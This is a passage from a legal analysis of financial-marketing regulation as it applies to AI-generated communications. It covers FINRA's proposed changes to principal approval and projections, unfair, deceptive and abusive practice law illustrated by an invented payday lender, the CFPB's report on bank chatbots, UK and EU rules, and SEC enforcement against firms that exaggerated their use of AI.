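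FINRA treated the posts as M1's communications, even though M1 did not write them, because it had paid people to make them on its behalf. The same reasoning applies at least as well to a generative system, because a model has no independent standing as a speaker and the firm controls its instructions. The case also shows how an ordinary-sounding answer can mislead. A chatbot asked when a margin loan is due could easily say that there is no fixed date, which is true but incomplete.

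### The proposal to end universal approval

FINRA's Notice 26-14, issued in July 2026, would let each firm decide which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. The firm would need written procedures reasonably designed to ensure that its communications meet the content standards. If those procedures let some material go out unreviewed, they should also provide for staff training and later surveillance to ensure that employees follow them. The firm would have to keep evidence that it carries out the procedures.

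FINRA's reasons partly concern social media, where its current guidance requires approval for static posts but not interactive ones. The two have become harder to tell apart now that readers can comment on or share almost anything. FINRA also thinks the distinction is a poor guide to risk, since an influencer who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest is a problem in either format.

The AI-related reasons are that messages are hard to classify in advance and that models write quickly and in large volumes. Commenters also told FINRA that requiring a person to approve each item does not fit with using AI to review communications. At one minute per message, a principal would need 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to read 50,000 emails. Few firms would pay for that, and a principal who tried it would soon stop reading each message carefully.

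The proposal lists eight factors for firms to consider. The table applies them to 50,000 AI-written emails promoting the Northlake portfolio, as if Northlake were a broker-dealer.

| Factor | The Northlake emails |
|---|---|
| Nature and complexity of the product, and the firm's familiarity with it | A portfolio sold on AI that its own staff may not understand |
| Qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the text | A model wrote it, so the skills of the people who test and supervise the model matter |
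| Whether it recommends an investment or promotes a product | It promotes the portfolio |
| Whether the product comes from an affiliate or another third party | No, although another company supplies the sentiment score |
| Whether it appears tailored to a specific audience or person | Yes, every email |
| Performance data, rankings or comparisons | The 18% gain |
| Medium and method of distribution | Bulk email |
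| History of problems with similar communications | Serious if tests have already found misleading messages |

FINRA gives the factors no weights, and AI authorship is not one of them. Most of them still favor reviewing these emails before use. The proposal would therefore give firms the most relief for routine messages and the least for the mass-produced sales copy that is hardest to review. A firm might have a principal approve the template, the permitted facts and the test results instead of each email. The notice may allow this, because it accepts AI communication tools as part of a reasonable system if firms vet, test and monitor them.

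The content standards would not change, firms would remain fully responsible for what they send, and a firm could still choose to have a principal approve everything. The notice would also change two filing rules. New members' first year of filing would start with their first submission instead of the day they joined, because many file nothing for months. Firms would file fund advertisements containing their own rankings with FINRA after use instead of before.

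### What FINRA's review data show

To support the proposal, FINRA published the results of its staff's reviews from 2023 to 2025.

| Retail communications filed | Number | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use, all kinds | 4,501 | 24% |
| Before first use, by new members in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| Before first use, with funds' self-published rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |
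| After first use | 172,898 | 10% |

New members account for most of the 24%. They submitted 889 of the roughly 1,080 non-compliant items filed before use. Of the 3,206 items that other members filed before use, about 190, or 6%, were non-compliant.

FINRA's argument that fund rankings are relatively low in risk is weaker when new members are excluded. FINRA compares the 13% rate for rankings with the 24% rate for everything filed before use, but without new members, the rate for all such filings is about half that for rankings. The 13% rate is also higher than the 10% for the group that these advertisements would join. Staff took an average of 15 business days in 2025 to review material filed after use, so an advertisement filed on the last permitted day could circulate for about five weeks before the firm heard of a problem.

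None of these percentages is an error rate for AI-written text, because FINRA did not sort the filings by how firms wrote them. The filings cover only certain kinds of communication, and a few firms supplied most of them (the average was 299 per firm and the median was eight). A principal had to approve each item before filing, whereas a chatbot's reply usually has no such check. "Non-compliant" is also broader than "misleading", because it covers any failure to meet the applicable standards.

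About 17,000 communications filed after use fell short of FINRA's standards, although a principal should have approved each one before use. Prior approval therefore lets many faults through. The number it catches is unknown because FINRA never sees the drafts that principals reject.

### The dispute over the proposal

Pressure to revise Rule 2210 came mostly from the industry. When FINRA asked for ideas on modernising its rules in 2025, Robinhood, Fidelity and SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, were among those that raised concerns or made recommendations about the rule. Supporters of the change can argue that principals who no longer have to approve routine posts have more time for risky ones. Large firms with many communications would probably save the most, and FINRA acknowledges that smaller firms may struggle with the initial cost of writing new procedures.

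The main objection is that the firm would decide which messages are low risk, and it has a financial reason to include the ones it sends most often. FINRA concedes that the change may reduce oversight of some communications, but it does not expect a "material loss of investor protections". Its data cannot confirm this, because they all come from a system in which principals approve the material first. Training, one of the proposed safeguards, is also less effective for AI than for people. A firm can teach its employees not to promise returns, but it has to test a model to find out whether the model's output promises them.

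The risk-based approach still seems right for chatbots, because requiring a principal to approve every message would either keep firms from using them or become approval in name only. It is less convincing for fixed advertisements, which a principal can review once for all recipients. FINRA could have kept mandatory approval for fixed advertisements and relaxed it only for text generated on demand.

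Comments closed on September 11, 2026. The change cannot take effect unless FINRA files it with the SEC and the SEC approves it. That process took eight months for FINRA's other recent amendment to Rule 2210. For now, firms should assume that retail communications need a principal's approval.

### Projections and targeted returns

The other amendment concerns projections of an investment's performance, which Rule 2210 generally bars broker-dealers from making. FINRA applies the ban to targeted returns too. A projection estimates future performance, usually from past data and assumptions, while a targeted return is a goal, such as "this strategy aims to earn 8% a year".

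The existing exceptions to the ban on performance projections are narrow. A firm may illustrate a mathematical principle, for instance with a calculator that shows how savings grow at a rate the user chooses, and may include price targets in research reports. It may offer an investment analysis tool that simulates the likelihood of various outcomes if it makes the prescribed disclosures. Separate rules allow some projections for options and security futures. If a chatbot simply tells a customer to expect an 8% return, none of these exceptions applies.

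On October 15, 2026 the SEC approved a further exception, for projections and targeted returns for a security, a portfolio or an investment strategy. Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, sets out its three conditions:

1. The firm must adopt and follow reasonable written procedures for keeping each projection relevant to its intended audience's probable finances and investment goals.
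2. It must give that audience enough information to understand the criteria and assumptions behind the figure, and its risks and limitations.
3. It must keep records of the figure's source.

The first two closely follow the conditions for hypothetical performance in the Marketing Rule. The new exception is narrower because it does not let broker-dealers present back-tested results, which FINRA declined requests to add. But FINRA's 2026 filing dropped an earlier version's ban on using back-tests to calculate a projection, so a back-test that a firm may not show investors could still influence the projection it does show. The amendment takes effect on February 1, 2027, according to FINRA's list of notices.

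FINRA dropped several requirements that were in the version filed in February 2026. Firms would have needed a reasonable basis for the criteria and assumptions behind a projection, with records to support it. They would also have had to disclose whether the figure was net of expected fees and why actual results might differ. FINRA had called the reasonable basis "foundational" and warned that projections could rest on guesswork without one.

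Trade groups objected that the requirement duplicated existing standards and that fund sponsors often do not share the data a broker-dealer would need to check their projections. In its June response to the comments, FINRA (2026) removed all three requirements. It reasoned that the general content standards already rule out unreasonable projections, and said it could not identify any projection without a reasonable basis that would comply with them. It also thought the two fixed disclosures might be too narrow, because a particular communication may need different ones.

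Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Just Let Brokers Put a Target Return in Writing*, accepts part of this reasoning but would have kept the fee disclosure, because a target before fees and a target after fees are different promises. The dollar difference grows with time. At 8% a year, $10,000 becomes about $21,600 after ten years. If the firm charges a fee of 1.5% of the account at the end of each year, the investor has about $18,600.

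The change to the recordkeeping condition may matter as much. Under the first version, an examiner could have asked for the evidence behind an 8% projection. Under the new one, the examiner is entitled to learn only where the figure came from, and must rely on the general standards to demand more. When someone else prepared the projection, FINRA expects the broker-dealer to evaluate the source and whether the available information supports the figure, but generally does not expect it to verify every assumption.

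Even the weaker condition would catch a common fault in AI-written text. If a model adds "this could earn 9% a year" to an email because similar sentences appear often in its training data, the firm has no source to record for that figure.

Firms generally cannot put projections in communications to a mass audience, including the general retail public, because they cannot judge what is relevant to people they know nothing about. FINRA intends projections only for investors with the expertise to understand their limits and the resources to analyse them. It expects the change to affect mainly institutional and other sophisticated investors, but the exception does not exclude investors simply because they are retail.

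NASAA, the association of state and other securities regulators, wanted a firmer limit. Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns* reports that the group asked FINRA to require procedures designed to ensure that retail recipients have this expertise and these resources. NASAA also wanted retail investors to receive projections only alongside a recommendation, which triggers Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule that requires a broker-dealer to act in the retail customer's best interest.

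FINRA refused both requests, saying that its content standards and the new conditions provided enough protection. NASAA had a point about the wording, because the condition itself refers to the audience's finances and objectives, while the expectation of expertise appears in FINRA's explanation of it. A firm could show that a growth projection suits the objectives of young, well-paid customers without showing that any of them understands it.

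The other arguments were about competition. The Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents the fund industry, strongly supported the amendment because it brings the conditions for broker-dealers into line with those for advisers. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, dismissed the competitive argument as a "race to the regulatory bottom" and warned that investors rely heavily on projections that are often very uncertain. Alignment is reasonable where the same investor can already get the figure from an adviser, but it is not a reason for removing the fee disclosure.

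The amendment will make little difference to a public chatbot, since its audience is usually the general public. A customer's request for a forecast does not remove the conditions. Under the Marketing Rule, by contrast, an unprompted one-to-one request can take a projection outside the rule. A firm that is both an adviser and a broker-dealer would need its chatbot to identify the capacity in which it is answering.

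### The Northlake advertisement from a broker-dealer

Suppose Northlake is a broker-dealer and emails its advertisement to 5,000 retail customers. The email is a retail communication that promotes a product, so a principal must approve it before Northlake sends it. If the portfolio were a registered mutual fund, Northlake would generally also have to file the email with FINRA within 10 business days of first use.

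A principal should reject the advertisement. The "AI" in the portfolio's name and the phrase "draws on millions of data points" are misleading because the sentiment score has never changed a trade. The 18% leaves out the fee, so a customer cannot tell that the real gain was 16.2%. Under the Marketing Rule, omitting the net figure is itself a violation. Under Rule 2210, FINRA would argue that the omission makes the 18% misleading, which should not be difficult. Omitting the 22% fall and the other portfolios' weaker results bears on whether the advertisement is fair and balanced, and the case for including the fall is stronger.

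It is less certain that the advertisement implies the 18% return will recur. Showing a past return cannot by itself imply this, or firms could never show one. But the present tense of "draws on" suggests that the method still works, and nothing in the text suggests otherwise.

"Our clients sleep better" is more likely to violate Rule 2210 than the FTC's test, because the FTC tolerates obvious exaggeration while Rule 2210 bans exaggerated claims outright. Northlake could reply that the line is too vague to be a claim, but it reassures customers without telling them anything about risk, and Northlake has no evidence that it is true.

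Northlake would break the ban on targeted returns if it added "We aim for 15% a year" before February 1, 2027. After that date, it could use the sentence in a presentation to experienced private-fund investors if it explained the assumptions and risks and recorded where the 15% came from. The sentence would still not belong in a mass email to retail customers.

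## Deceptive, unfair and abusive marketing of loans and accounts

Advertisements for loans, bank accounts and payment services fall under a broader ban than those of investment advisers and broker-dealers. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids banks, lenders, payment companies and their service providers from engaging in "unfair, deceptive, or abusive" acts or practices in consumer finance. "Deceptive" means essentially what it means in FTC law, so a lender is responsible for implied claims as well as express ones. Even entirely accurate marketing can be unfair or abusive.

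### What "unfair" and "abusive" add

Under the U.S. Code (2024), a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. Suppose a bank truthfully announces a new monthly fee, but its chatbot gives customers no way to close the account before the first charge. Customers cannot avoid the fee, even though the bank has not misled them.

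A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition of the product. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of any of three things:

- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions
- the consumer's inability to protect their own interests in choosing or using it
- the consumer's reasonable reliance on the firm to act in their interests

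Congress added this ban after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when lenders had profited from mortgages that borrowers could not repay. Sheila Bair, then head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), told Congress in 2007 that unfairness could be a restrictive standard and that "abusive" would be more flexible.

The CFPB's 2023 *Policy Statement on Abusive Acts or Practices* is the fullest official account of the term "abusive". In the Bureau's view, a regulator did not have to prove substantial injury. A consumer's lack of understanding counted even if the firm had done nothing to cause it and a more careful person would have understood. Unlike the FTC's significant-minority test for deception, the Bureau's standard did not require a minimum number of people to be confused.

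Two of the Bureau's cases involve different kinds of abusive conduct. In one, it alleged that a cheque-cashing company interfered with customers' understanding by making employees count out money on top of the receipt to hide the fee. In the other, a debt-relief company knowingly enrolled people who were highly unlikely to be able to complete its programme, and collected fees from them anyway. Such a company could describe its programme accurately and still take unreasonable advantage of customers who did not realise how long it would take.

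| | Deceptive | Unfair | Abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the practice be likely to mislead? | Yes | No | No |
| Must the regulator show actual or likely substantial injury? | No | Yes | No |
| How careful must the consumer be? | Must read the message reasonably | Must take reasonable steps to avoid harm | Need not be careful for "lack of understanding", on the CFPB's 2023 reading |
| Can benefits to consumers outweigh the harm? | No | Yes | No separate test, but benefits may affect what is "unreasonable" |

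BPI (2023), a trade group for large banks, disputed this reading. It argued that abusive conduct must be "something more egregious than something unfair or deceptive", and that the Bureau was objecting to routine practices. The statute does not rank the three terms that way, but the group had a point about predictability, because a firm cannot easily tell in advance what counts as taking unreasonable advantage of consumers.

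The Bureau withdrew the statement in May 2025. It had issued an earlier one in 2020 and rescinded it in 2021. The statutory definition has not changed, so a court would now start from that text and earlier cases.

### An accurate message to a borrower in distress

Take an invented lender, Calder, which makes two-week loans. Its model can see from a customer's bank data that she has $40 left and that her rent is due on Friday. At 11:40 on Wednesday night it sends her this:

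> Rent due Friday? You can have $500 in your account within ten minutes. You repay $575 in two weeks. APR: 391%.

Every statement is true. The annual percentage rate (APR) is the $75 fee divided by the $500 loan and scaled up from 14 days to a year. But Calder knows that 70% of borrowers in her position cannot repay on time, so they pay another $75 to extend the loan for two weeks, often repeatedly. A borrower who pays that fee eight times has spent $600 and still owes the original $500.

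Deception would be hard to prove. A regulator could argue that "You repay $575 in two weeks" implies that someone in her position will probably repay on time, but Calder would reply that the sentence only states when the loan is due.

An unfairness case also has a weakness because the customer knows the price and can ignore the message, even though $600 in fees could be a substantial injury. Calder would also argue that the loan may have kept her housed. The case would be stronger if Calder had a free repayment plan and its chatbot kept borrowers from finding it.

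The ban on abusive practices fits the facts best. The customer knows the fee but probably not the 70% figure, which Calder knows. In its 2023 statement, the CFPB argued that people can know a risk exists and still lack understanding of it, because they may not realise how likely it is. The Bureau used similar reasoning in its 2017 payday lending rule, part of which it later rescinded.

She may also be unable to protect her interests, because she has two days to find the rent and no savings. Her lack of money would not be enough by itself, since the Bureau accepted that merely serving people without means is not abusive. Calder would also need to have taken unreasonable advantage of her position, and the timing would be the best evidence of that.

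Suppose Calder had tested the same text at two times of day, and 4% of customers accepted at noon while 9% of similar customers accepted near midnight. The difference could just mean that people deal with their bills at night. If the midnight borrowers also extended their loans repeatedly more often, Calder would appear to be profiting from moments when people judge badly. A model set to maximise accepted loans could result in texts being sent near midnight without anyone at Calder deciding to exploit tired customers. The statutory definition does not mention intent, so the lack of it would not be a complete defence.

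A regulator using the 2023 reading would have a plausible case against Calder. A court that shared the banks' view would probably require worse conduct than making a clear offer at a bad moment. If the message came from a budgeting app that promised to look after its users' money, the case would be stronger under either view, because the customer could reasonably have relied on that promise.

### "No hidden fees", "pre-approved" and "up to"

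Most cases about loan advertising are more ordinary than Calder's and depend on what a short phrase leads borrowers to expect. The FTC sued the online lender LendingClub in 2018 for promising applicants a specific loan amount with "no hidden fees". According to the FTC, the company deducted hundreds or thousands of dollars from the loan before paying it out.

Someone offered a $10,000 loan with "no hidden fees" would expect to receive $10,000, even though the phrase does not literally say so. If the lender keeps $600, the borrower receives $9,400 but still pays interest on $10,000. On a one-year loan at 10%, repaid in one sum, the borrower would pay back $11,000, which is an effective rate of about 17% (11,000 ÷ 9,400 − 1).

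LendingClub agreed in 2021 to pay $18 million to settle the FTC's charges, which also included an accusation that it told people their loans were approved when they were not. No court decided whether the claims were deceptive. The FTC also required the company to clearly disclose the up-front fee and the total amount the borrower would receive. The total amount matters more because it directly corrects the borrower's false expectation of how much money they will get.

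Credit Karma, which shows its users offers from lenders and card companies, told some users that they were "pre-approved" for credit. The FTC alleged that this misled people into thinking they were certain to get the credit, when a lender could still reject them. The FTC published a remark by an employee who had seen the problem: "If all you have is a good chance then we should call it that." The company agreed in 2022 to pay $3 million.

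The complaint also described how companies choose such wording through A/B testing, in which they show two versions of a message to different groups and keep the one that produces more sales. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC enters into consent order with Credit Karma* (2022) reports that the FTC linked this method to "dark patterns", designs that trick people into acting in the company's interest. The agency also cited customer complaints and training materials that prepared staff for questions from "pre-approved" people whose applications had failed.

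A/B testing is lawful, and a clearer message can win a test. But the test measures sales, so it doesn't show whether a phrase won because people understood it or misread it. A firm that lets a generative system write and test hundreds of versions has the same problem on a larger scale. It could reduce the risk by also checking what readers of the winning version believe, for instance by asking how likely they think approval is.

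In a third case, Cleo AI, whose app combines cash advances with a chat assistant, agreed in March 2025 to pay $17 million. The FTC alleged that it advertised fast advances of up to hundreds of dollars when almost no users could get the largest amounts, and that it charged extra for same-day money. An "up to" claim is true if one customer qualifies for the maximum, but many readers will take that amount as a realistic prospect. The case was about the company's promotional promises, not text written by a language model.

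### The CFPB's 2023 report on bank chatbots

In June 2023, the CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* reported that the financial industry had adopted chatbots mainly to save money. The ten largest commercial banks all used them, and about 98 million people, or 37% of the US population, had dealt with a bank's chatbot in 2022. Many of the chatbots were simple programs that matched keywords to stored answers, and banks had only begun to experiment with language models.

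The Bureau drew heavily on customers' complaints. One person tried to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due, repeatedly failed to get help from a virtual assistant and expected a late fee. Others could not get a chatbot to recognise that they were disputing a charge. The Bureau called these exchanges "doom loops". It also cited a survey in which 78% of people who had used a chatbot needed a human afterwards. Complaints come from people with problems, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

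The Bureau took the position that chatbots must comply with existing consumer finance law, and that a wrong answer may itself be a violation where the law requires accurate information. It also warned that automated systems might be less likely than employees to waive a fee. Firms seeking revenue might spend more on a system's ability to promote products than on its ability to help, which could result in a chatbot that can sell a credit card but cannot register a dispute about it.

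Parts of the report are out of date. A language model can recognise a complaint without an exact keyword, and its more serious fault is giving wrong answers that sound confident. The legal argument applies to any type of chatbot, since the ban on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices covers them all.

### What federal agencies enforce in late 2026

The CFPB is still open, but given the cutbacks the GAO documented, lenders have little reason to expect it to sue them. Court rulings have protected its funding but do not require it to bring cases. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that the administration's 2025 attempt to halt that funding was unlawful and unconstitutional, the third such decision according to Berry's *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (2026).

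Mark Paoletta, the CFPB's chief legal officer, has been its acting director since August, as Berry reported in *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits* (2026). The Senate Banking Committee approved Brian Johnson, the nominee for the permanent post, on a party-line vote in September, according to Williams's *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking* (2026). The full Senate does not appear to have confirmed him by early December.

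The Bureau may also narrow the law itself. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB releases 2026 regulatory agenda detailing planned rulemakings* (2026) lists a possible rule to clarify "unfair", "deceptive" and "abusive", with a first step expected in November 2026. Russell Vought, then acting director, asked Congress in July to define the terms more precisely so that future regulators could not abuse them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Vought calls for more CFPB oversight, says open banking proposal coming soon* (2026). The House Financial Services Committee's *Consumer Financial Protection Accountability and Reform Act of 2026* (2026), a bill drafted in August, has a section on "undefined descriptions of abusive acts and practices". A stricter definition would matter most for cases like Calder's, where the message is true, and would do little to help a lender that promises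 "no hidden fees" and charges one.

The FTC can still act against non-bank lenders and fintechs for deceptive or unfair marketing, though the FTC Act does not ban abusive practices. Bank regulators check marketing during examinations. The FDIC's manual (2024) directs examiners to both the FTC Act and the Dodd-Frank provisions. Examination findings are usually confidential, so a bank may have to correct an advertisement without the public hearing of it.

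### What the states do

State attorneys general can enforce Dodd-Frank's ban as well as their own states' consumer-protection laws. Under Dodd-Frank, they can sue state-chartered banks and non-bank lenders for violating the ban itself, but they can sue national banks only for violating CFPB rules. *Awaiting the CFPB's next act ahead of Vought's departure* (Wolak, 2026) describes states as expanding enforcement while the Bureau waits for a new director.

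A dispute over savings accounts shows a state taking over from the Bureau. In January 2025 the CFPB sued Capital One, which had marketed its "360 Savings" account as a high-interest account and then launched a nearly identical one, "360 Performance Savings", with a higher rate. At one point the new account paid more than 4% while the old one paid 0.3%, a difference of more than $370 a year on $10,000. The Bureau alleged that the bank had kept existing customers from learning of the difference. The Bureau dropped the case in February, and New York's attorney general filed her own in May. The central allegation was again about an implied claim, that a customer with a "high interest" account already had the bank's good rate.

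New York's general consumer statute used to cover only deceptive practices. Since February 2026, the attorney general has also been able to sue over unfair and abusive ones, under definitions close to Dodd-Frank's, but consumers who sue must still rely on deception. California has had a similar ban for many financial companies since 2021. A message like Calder's therefore probably carries more legal risk in these two states than at the federal level.

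A few states have added laws about bots and generative AI. California forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive people into a purchase. In Utah, a company can't escape the state's main consumer-protection laws by arguing that generative AI made the statement.

Federal and state authorities do not appear to have brought any public action yet against a lender or bank over marketing text written by a language model. This does not show that such text has been harmless, because borrowers rarely know who or what wrote an offer, and regulators can prove deception without knowing.

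### The British and EU standard

Britain and the European Union start from a general duty that promotions be "clear, fair and not misleading" (EU law puts "fair" first). This duty covers advertisements that are merely obscure or one-sided, as well as the misleading ones covered by the American test of deception. It therefore includes some of what American law treats as abusive.

In the UK, a business may promote an investment or a loan only if the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has authorised the business, an authorised firm has approved the promotion's content, or an exemption applies. Since February 2024, authorised firms have generally needed specific FCA permission to approve promotions for outsiders. An authorised firm can issue its own promotions and decide who signs them off, without needing an equivalent of FINRA's registered principal.

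These rules don't fit chatbots well. The FCA's investment rules bar a firm from approving a promotion made in the course of an "interactive dialogue". If a chatbot conversation counts as one, an unauthorised technology company could not make its investment chatbot lawful by having an authorised firm approve it.

The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, goes further. Firms must communicate in a way that the intended customers are likely to understand and that equips them to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. Where appropriate, firms must test their communications and monitor the results. They must also avoid causing foreseeable harm. Calder would struggle to meet that last requirement, because it can predict the repeated extensions from its own data.

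The EU's main law for investments is the MiFID II directive. It requires marketing to be identifiable as marketing and to present risks fairly and prominently alongside benefits. A firm that advertises a gross return must disclose the effect of fees, so the Northlake advertisement's 18% figure, given without that disclosure, would break EU rules too. These duties apply whether a person or a model wrote the text.

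EU countries had to apply a new consumer credit directive from November 20, 2026. It bans advertisements that suggest credit will improve a borrower's financial situation, and requires lenders to tell consumers when automated processing of their personal data has produced a personalised offer. Calder would have to disclose that its model had tailored the offer, but the customer might not learn why the offer arrived at midnight.

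The EU's AI Act adds transparency duties, which its original text scheduled for August 2, 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of generative systems must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market until December 2 to add these marks. A separate duty to label AI-written text for readers covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Most advertising copy would probably not need this label.

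The AI Act's closest counterpart to "abusive" is its ban, which has applied since February 2025, on AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban covers systems that materially distort the person's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm, even if nobody intended the distortion. A regulator could use it against Calder, but would have to show that the midnight message distorted the customer's decision and that several hundred dollars in fees was significant harm to someone with $40 in the bank.

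## AI washing and what a claim to use AI implies

The "AI" in the name of Northlake's portfolio is an example of AI washing. The SEC uses the term for businesses that exaggerate or misrepresent their use of AI to attract investors, according to Seward & Kissel (2024). The term also covers false claims about what a firm's AI can do. Regulators, prosecutors and investors bring these cases under the ordinary law of fraud and advertising, because AI washing is not a separate offence.

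### Five kinds of AI washing

| Kind | Typical express claim | What readers also infer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | "Our AI picks your investments" | The firm has a working system, and the fee pays for it |
| AI that does not do the advertised task | "Powered by AI" | The AI does the part of the job that customers care about |
| People doing work credited to AI | "95% automated" | The firm can grow without hiring many more people |
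| Another company's AI presented as the firm's own | "Our technology" | The firm owns something its rivals cannot simply buy |
| Results credited to AI without evidence | "Our AI beat the market" | Somebody has compared the results with and without AI |

One firm can do several of these at once, and what people infer from its claims is often worth more to it than what the claims state. Software that takes restaurant orders by itself can serve another restaurant at little extra cost, whereas if people in a call centre take the orders, each new restaurant adds to the payroll. An investor who thinks the work is automated will therefore pay more for the company's shares.

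Five cases from March 2024 to April 2025 cover all of these kinds.

| Defendant | Date | Main provisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | March 2024 | Advisers Act 206(2) and 206(4), including the Marketing Rule | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | March 2024 | The same | $175,000 penalty |
| Rimar Capital, its owner and a board member | October 2024 | Rule 10b-5; Securities Act 17(a); Advisers Act 206(1) and 206(2) | $310,000 in penalties; $213,611 in repaid gains and interest |
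| Presto Automation | January 2025 | Securities Act 17(a)(2); Exchange Act reporting rules | Order to stop; no penalty |
| Albert Saniger, founder of Nate | April 2025 | Criminal securities fraud and wire fraud; parallel SEC suit | Charged |

The first four settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court has tested them.

### Advisers that claimed AI they did not have

Delphia, an adviser in Toronto, asked clients for their social media, banking and shopping data. It told them that its AI learned from this data which companies were about to succeed. It also promised that its technology "turns your data into an unfair investing advantage" (quoted in Davis Polk's *Investment Management & Funds Regulatory Update*, 2024). Delphia collected data, but the SEC (2024) found that Delphia did not have the AI capabilities it claimed.

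Delphia admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had never used client data to choose investments. It corrected some of its statements but kept telling people that the data helped to "power our algorithm". Someone at the firm must have known by then that this was false. The SEC nevertheless settled for charges that do not require scienter, as White & Case's *New Settlements Demonstrate the SEC's Ongoing Efforts to Hold Companies Accountable* points out. Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024) lists charges under the same two sections of the Advisers Act against both firms.

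Global Predictions, an internet adviser in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and offered "expert AI-driven forecasts". The SEC found both claims false or misleading. The firm also claimed that its models beat the International Monetary Fund's forecasts by 34%, but it didn't identify the forecasts or keep any records to support the figure. This claim is the fifth kind of AI washing, because a figure as exact as 34% implies that someone did the comparison. The firm's penalty also covered faults unrelated to AI, such as advertising a tax service it did not offer.

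The firm later said it had clarified how it uses AI in its marketing, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *SEC Fines Two Firms for Bogus Artificial Intelligence Claims*. This suggests it thought it had some AI to describe. It can be hard to tell from a settlement whether a firm had no AI or had AI that did not do the advertised task.

Rimar Capital made bolder claims, though its owner, Itai Liptz, was its only employee. The SEC found in *In the Matter of Rimar Capital USA, Inc* (2024) that he and a board member, Clifford Boro, raised $3.725 million from 45 investors by describing an AI-driven platform for trading shares and crypto assets, among other things. Rimar had no trading application at the time. The programmers and data systems in its pitch belonged to overseas companies it did not own, as did most of the returns it advertised, including "46% CAGR" (compound annual growth)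 since 2015. At least 20 of the investors also became Rimar's advisory clients.

The SEC found that Liptz knew the claims were false or was reckless. It fined him $250,000 and barred him from the industry, with a right to reapply after five years. Boro had relied on Liptz for the accuracy of the material he passed on. The SEC charged Boro only under the negligence provisions and fined him $60,000, reasoning that a board member using reasonable care would have discovered that the claims were false. His reliance on Liptz was not a defence, and relying on a language model to draft a pitch would probably not be a better one.

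Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, described how firms can make such claims without planning to deceive. Some, he said, may promote AI before they have built it, and then never build it. Delphia seems to fit that account. A generative system that drafts copy from an old product plan could easily repeat the mistake, because the plan does not show whether the work was finished.

### Presto and the rate that left people out

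Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at restaurant drive-throughs. Securities law applied to what it told investors because it was raising money from them, even though it was not a financial firm. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) deals more closely with implied claims than the orders against the advisers do.

From November 2021 to September 2022, every unit Presto had installed ran on speech recognition from another company, Hi Auto. Presto called it "our technology" and "Presto's speech recognition technology". The SEC found that these phrases implied that Presto had developed or owned the technology. A press release mentioned that Presto had partnered with Hi Auto, but the SEC considered this inadequate because readers could not tell that Hi Auto's technology powered every unit.

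Presto's use of "our" mattered because the company was presenting itself to investors as a technology company. People often say "our" about things they license, and a restaurant that talks about "our payroll software" misleads nobody. An investment bank later asked Presto whether it could keep serving its largest customer if the supplier stopped working with it.

Presto also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, which was the share of orders completed without help from restaurant staff. The rate did not account for workers in the Philippines and India, who typed in every order taken by the first version of Presto's own software. An improved version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person for about 70% of orders.

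The SEC had good evidence of what the phrase conveyed. A stock analyst who followed Presto understood the rate to cover all human help. One executive warned colleagues that citing an automation rate "infers no supervision which isn't true", and another objected that AI was "doing NONE of the work". The analyst's mistake, like a consumer survey in an FTC case, is evidence of how the audience understood the claim, and the messages show that people inside the company expected that misunderstanding.

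Presto also made a plainly false statement, that its product was "eliminating human order taking". The SEC objected to that claim for the Hi Auto units too, because Presto did not know how much human help Hi Auto's system needed. An adviser that buys AI from a supplier could make the same error by advertising a capability it has never checked.

### Nate and the hidden dashboard

Nate's shopping app promised to complete a purchase on any website with one tap. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Saniger, the CEO, told investors the app worked "without human intervention" except in rare cases when the AI failed. Prosecutors allege that its automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. The SEC's parallel suit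 alleges that he claimed a rate above 90% (Holland & Knight, 2025). DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on "AI washing"* (2025) puts the money raised at about $42 million. Each criminal count carries a maximum of 20 years in prison.

The facts resemble Presto's, but the charges are far more serious. Prosecutors say that Saniger told employees to keep the automation rate secret and restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it. Such concealment would be strong evidence of intent. Presto's executives also knew the truth, but the SEC charged that company only with negligence and reporting failures. The SEC considered Presto's poor finances, cooperation and corrections when it settled, so the order is weak support for the idea that executives who know a statistic is misleading are merely careless.

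### Theft with AI as bait

The SEC's suits of September 29, 2026 belong in a separate category. The agency accuses two online platforms, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro, of promising AI-powered trading and stealing customers' money. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that, according to the SEC, no trading took place on either platform. TSAI Pro offered to rent trading bots to customers, who lost more than $2.5 million.

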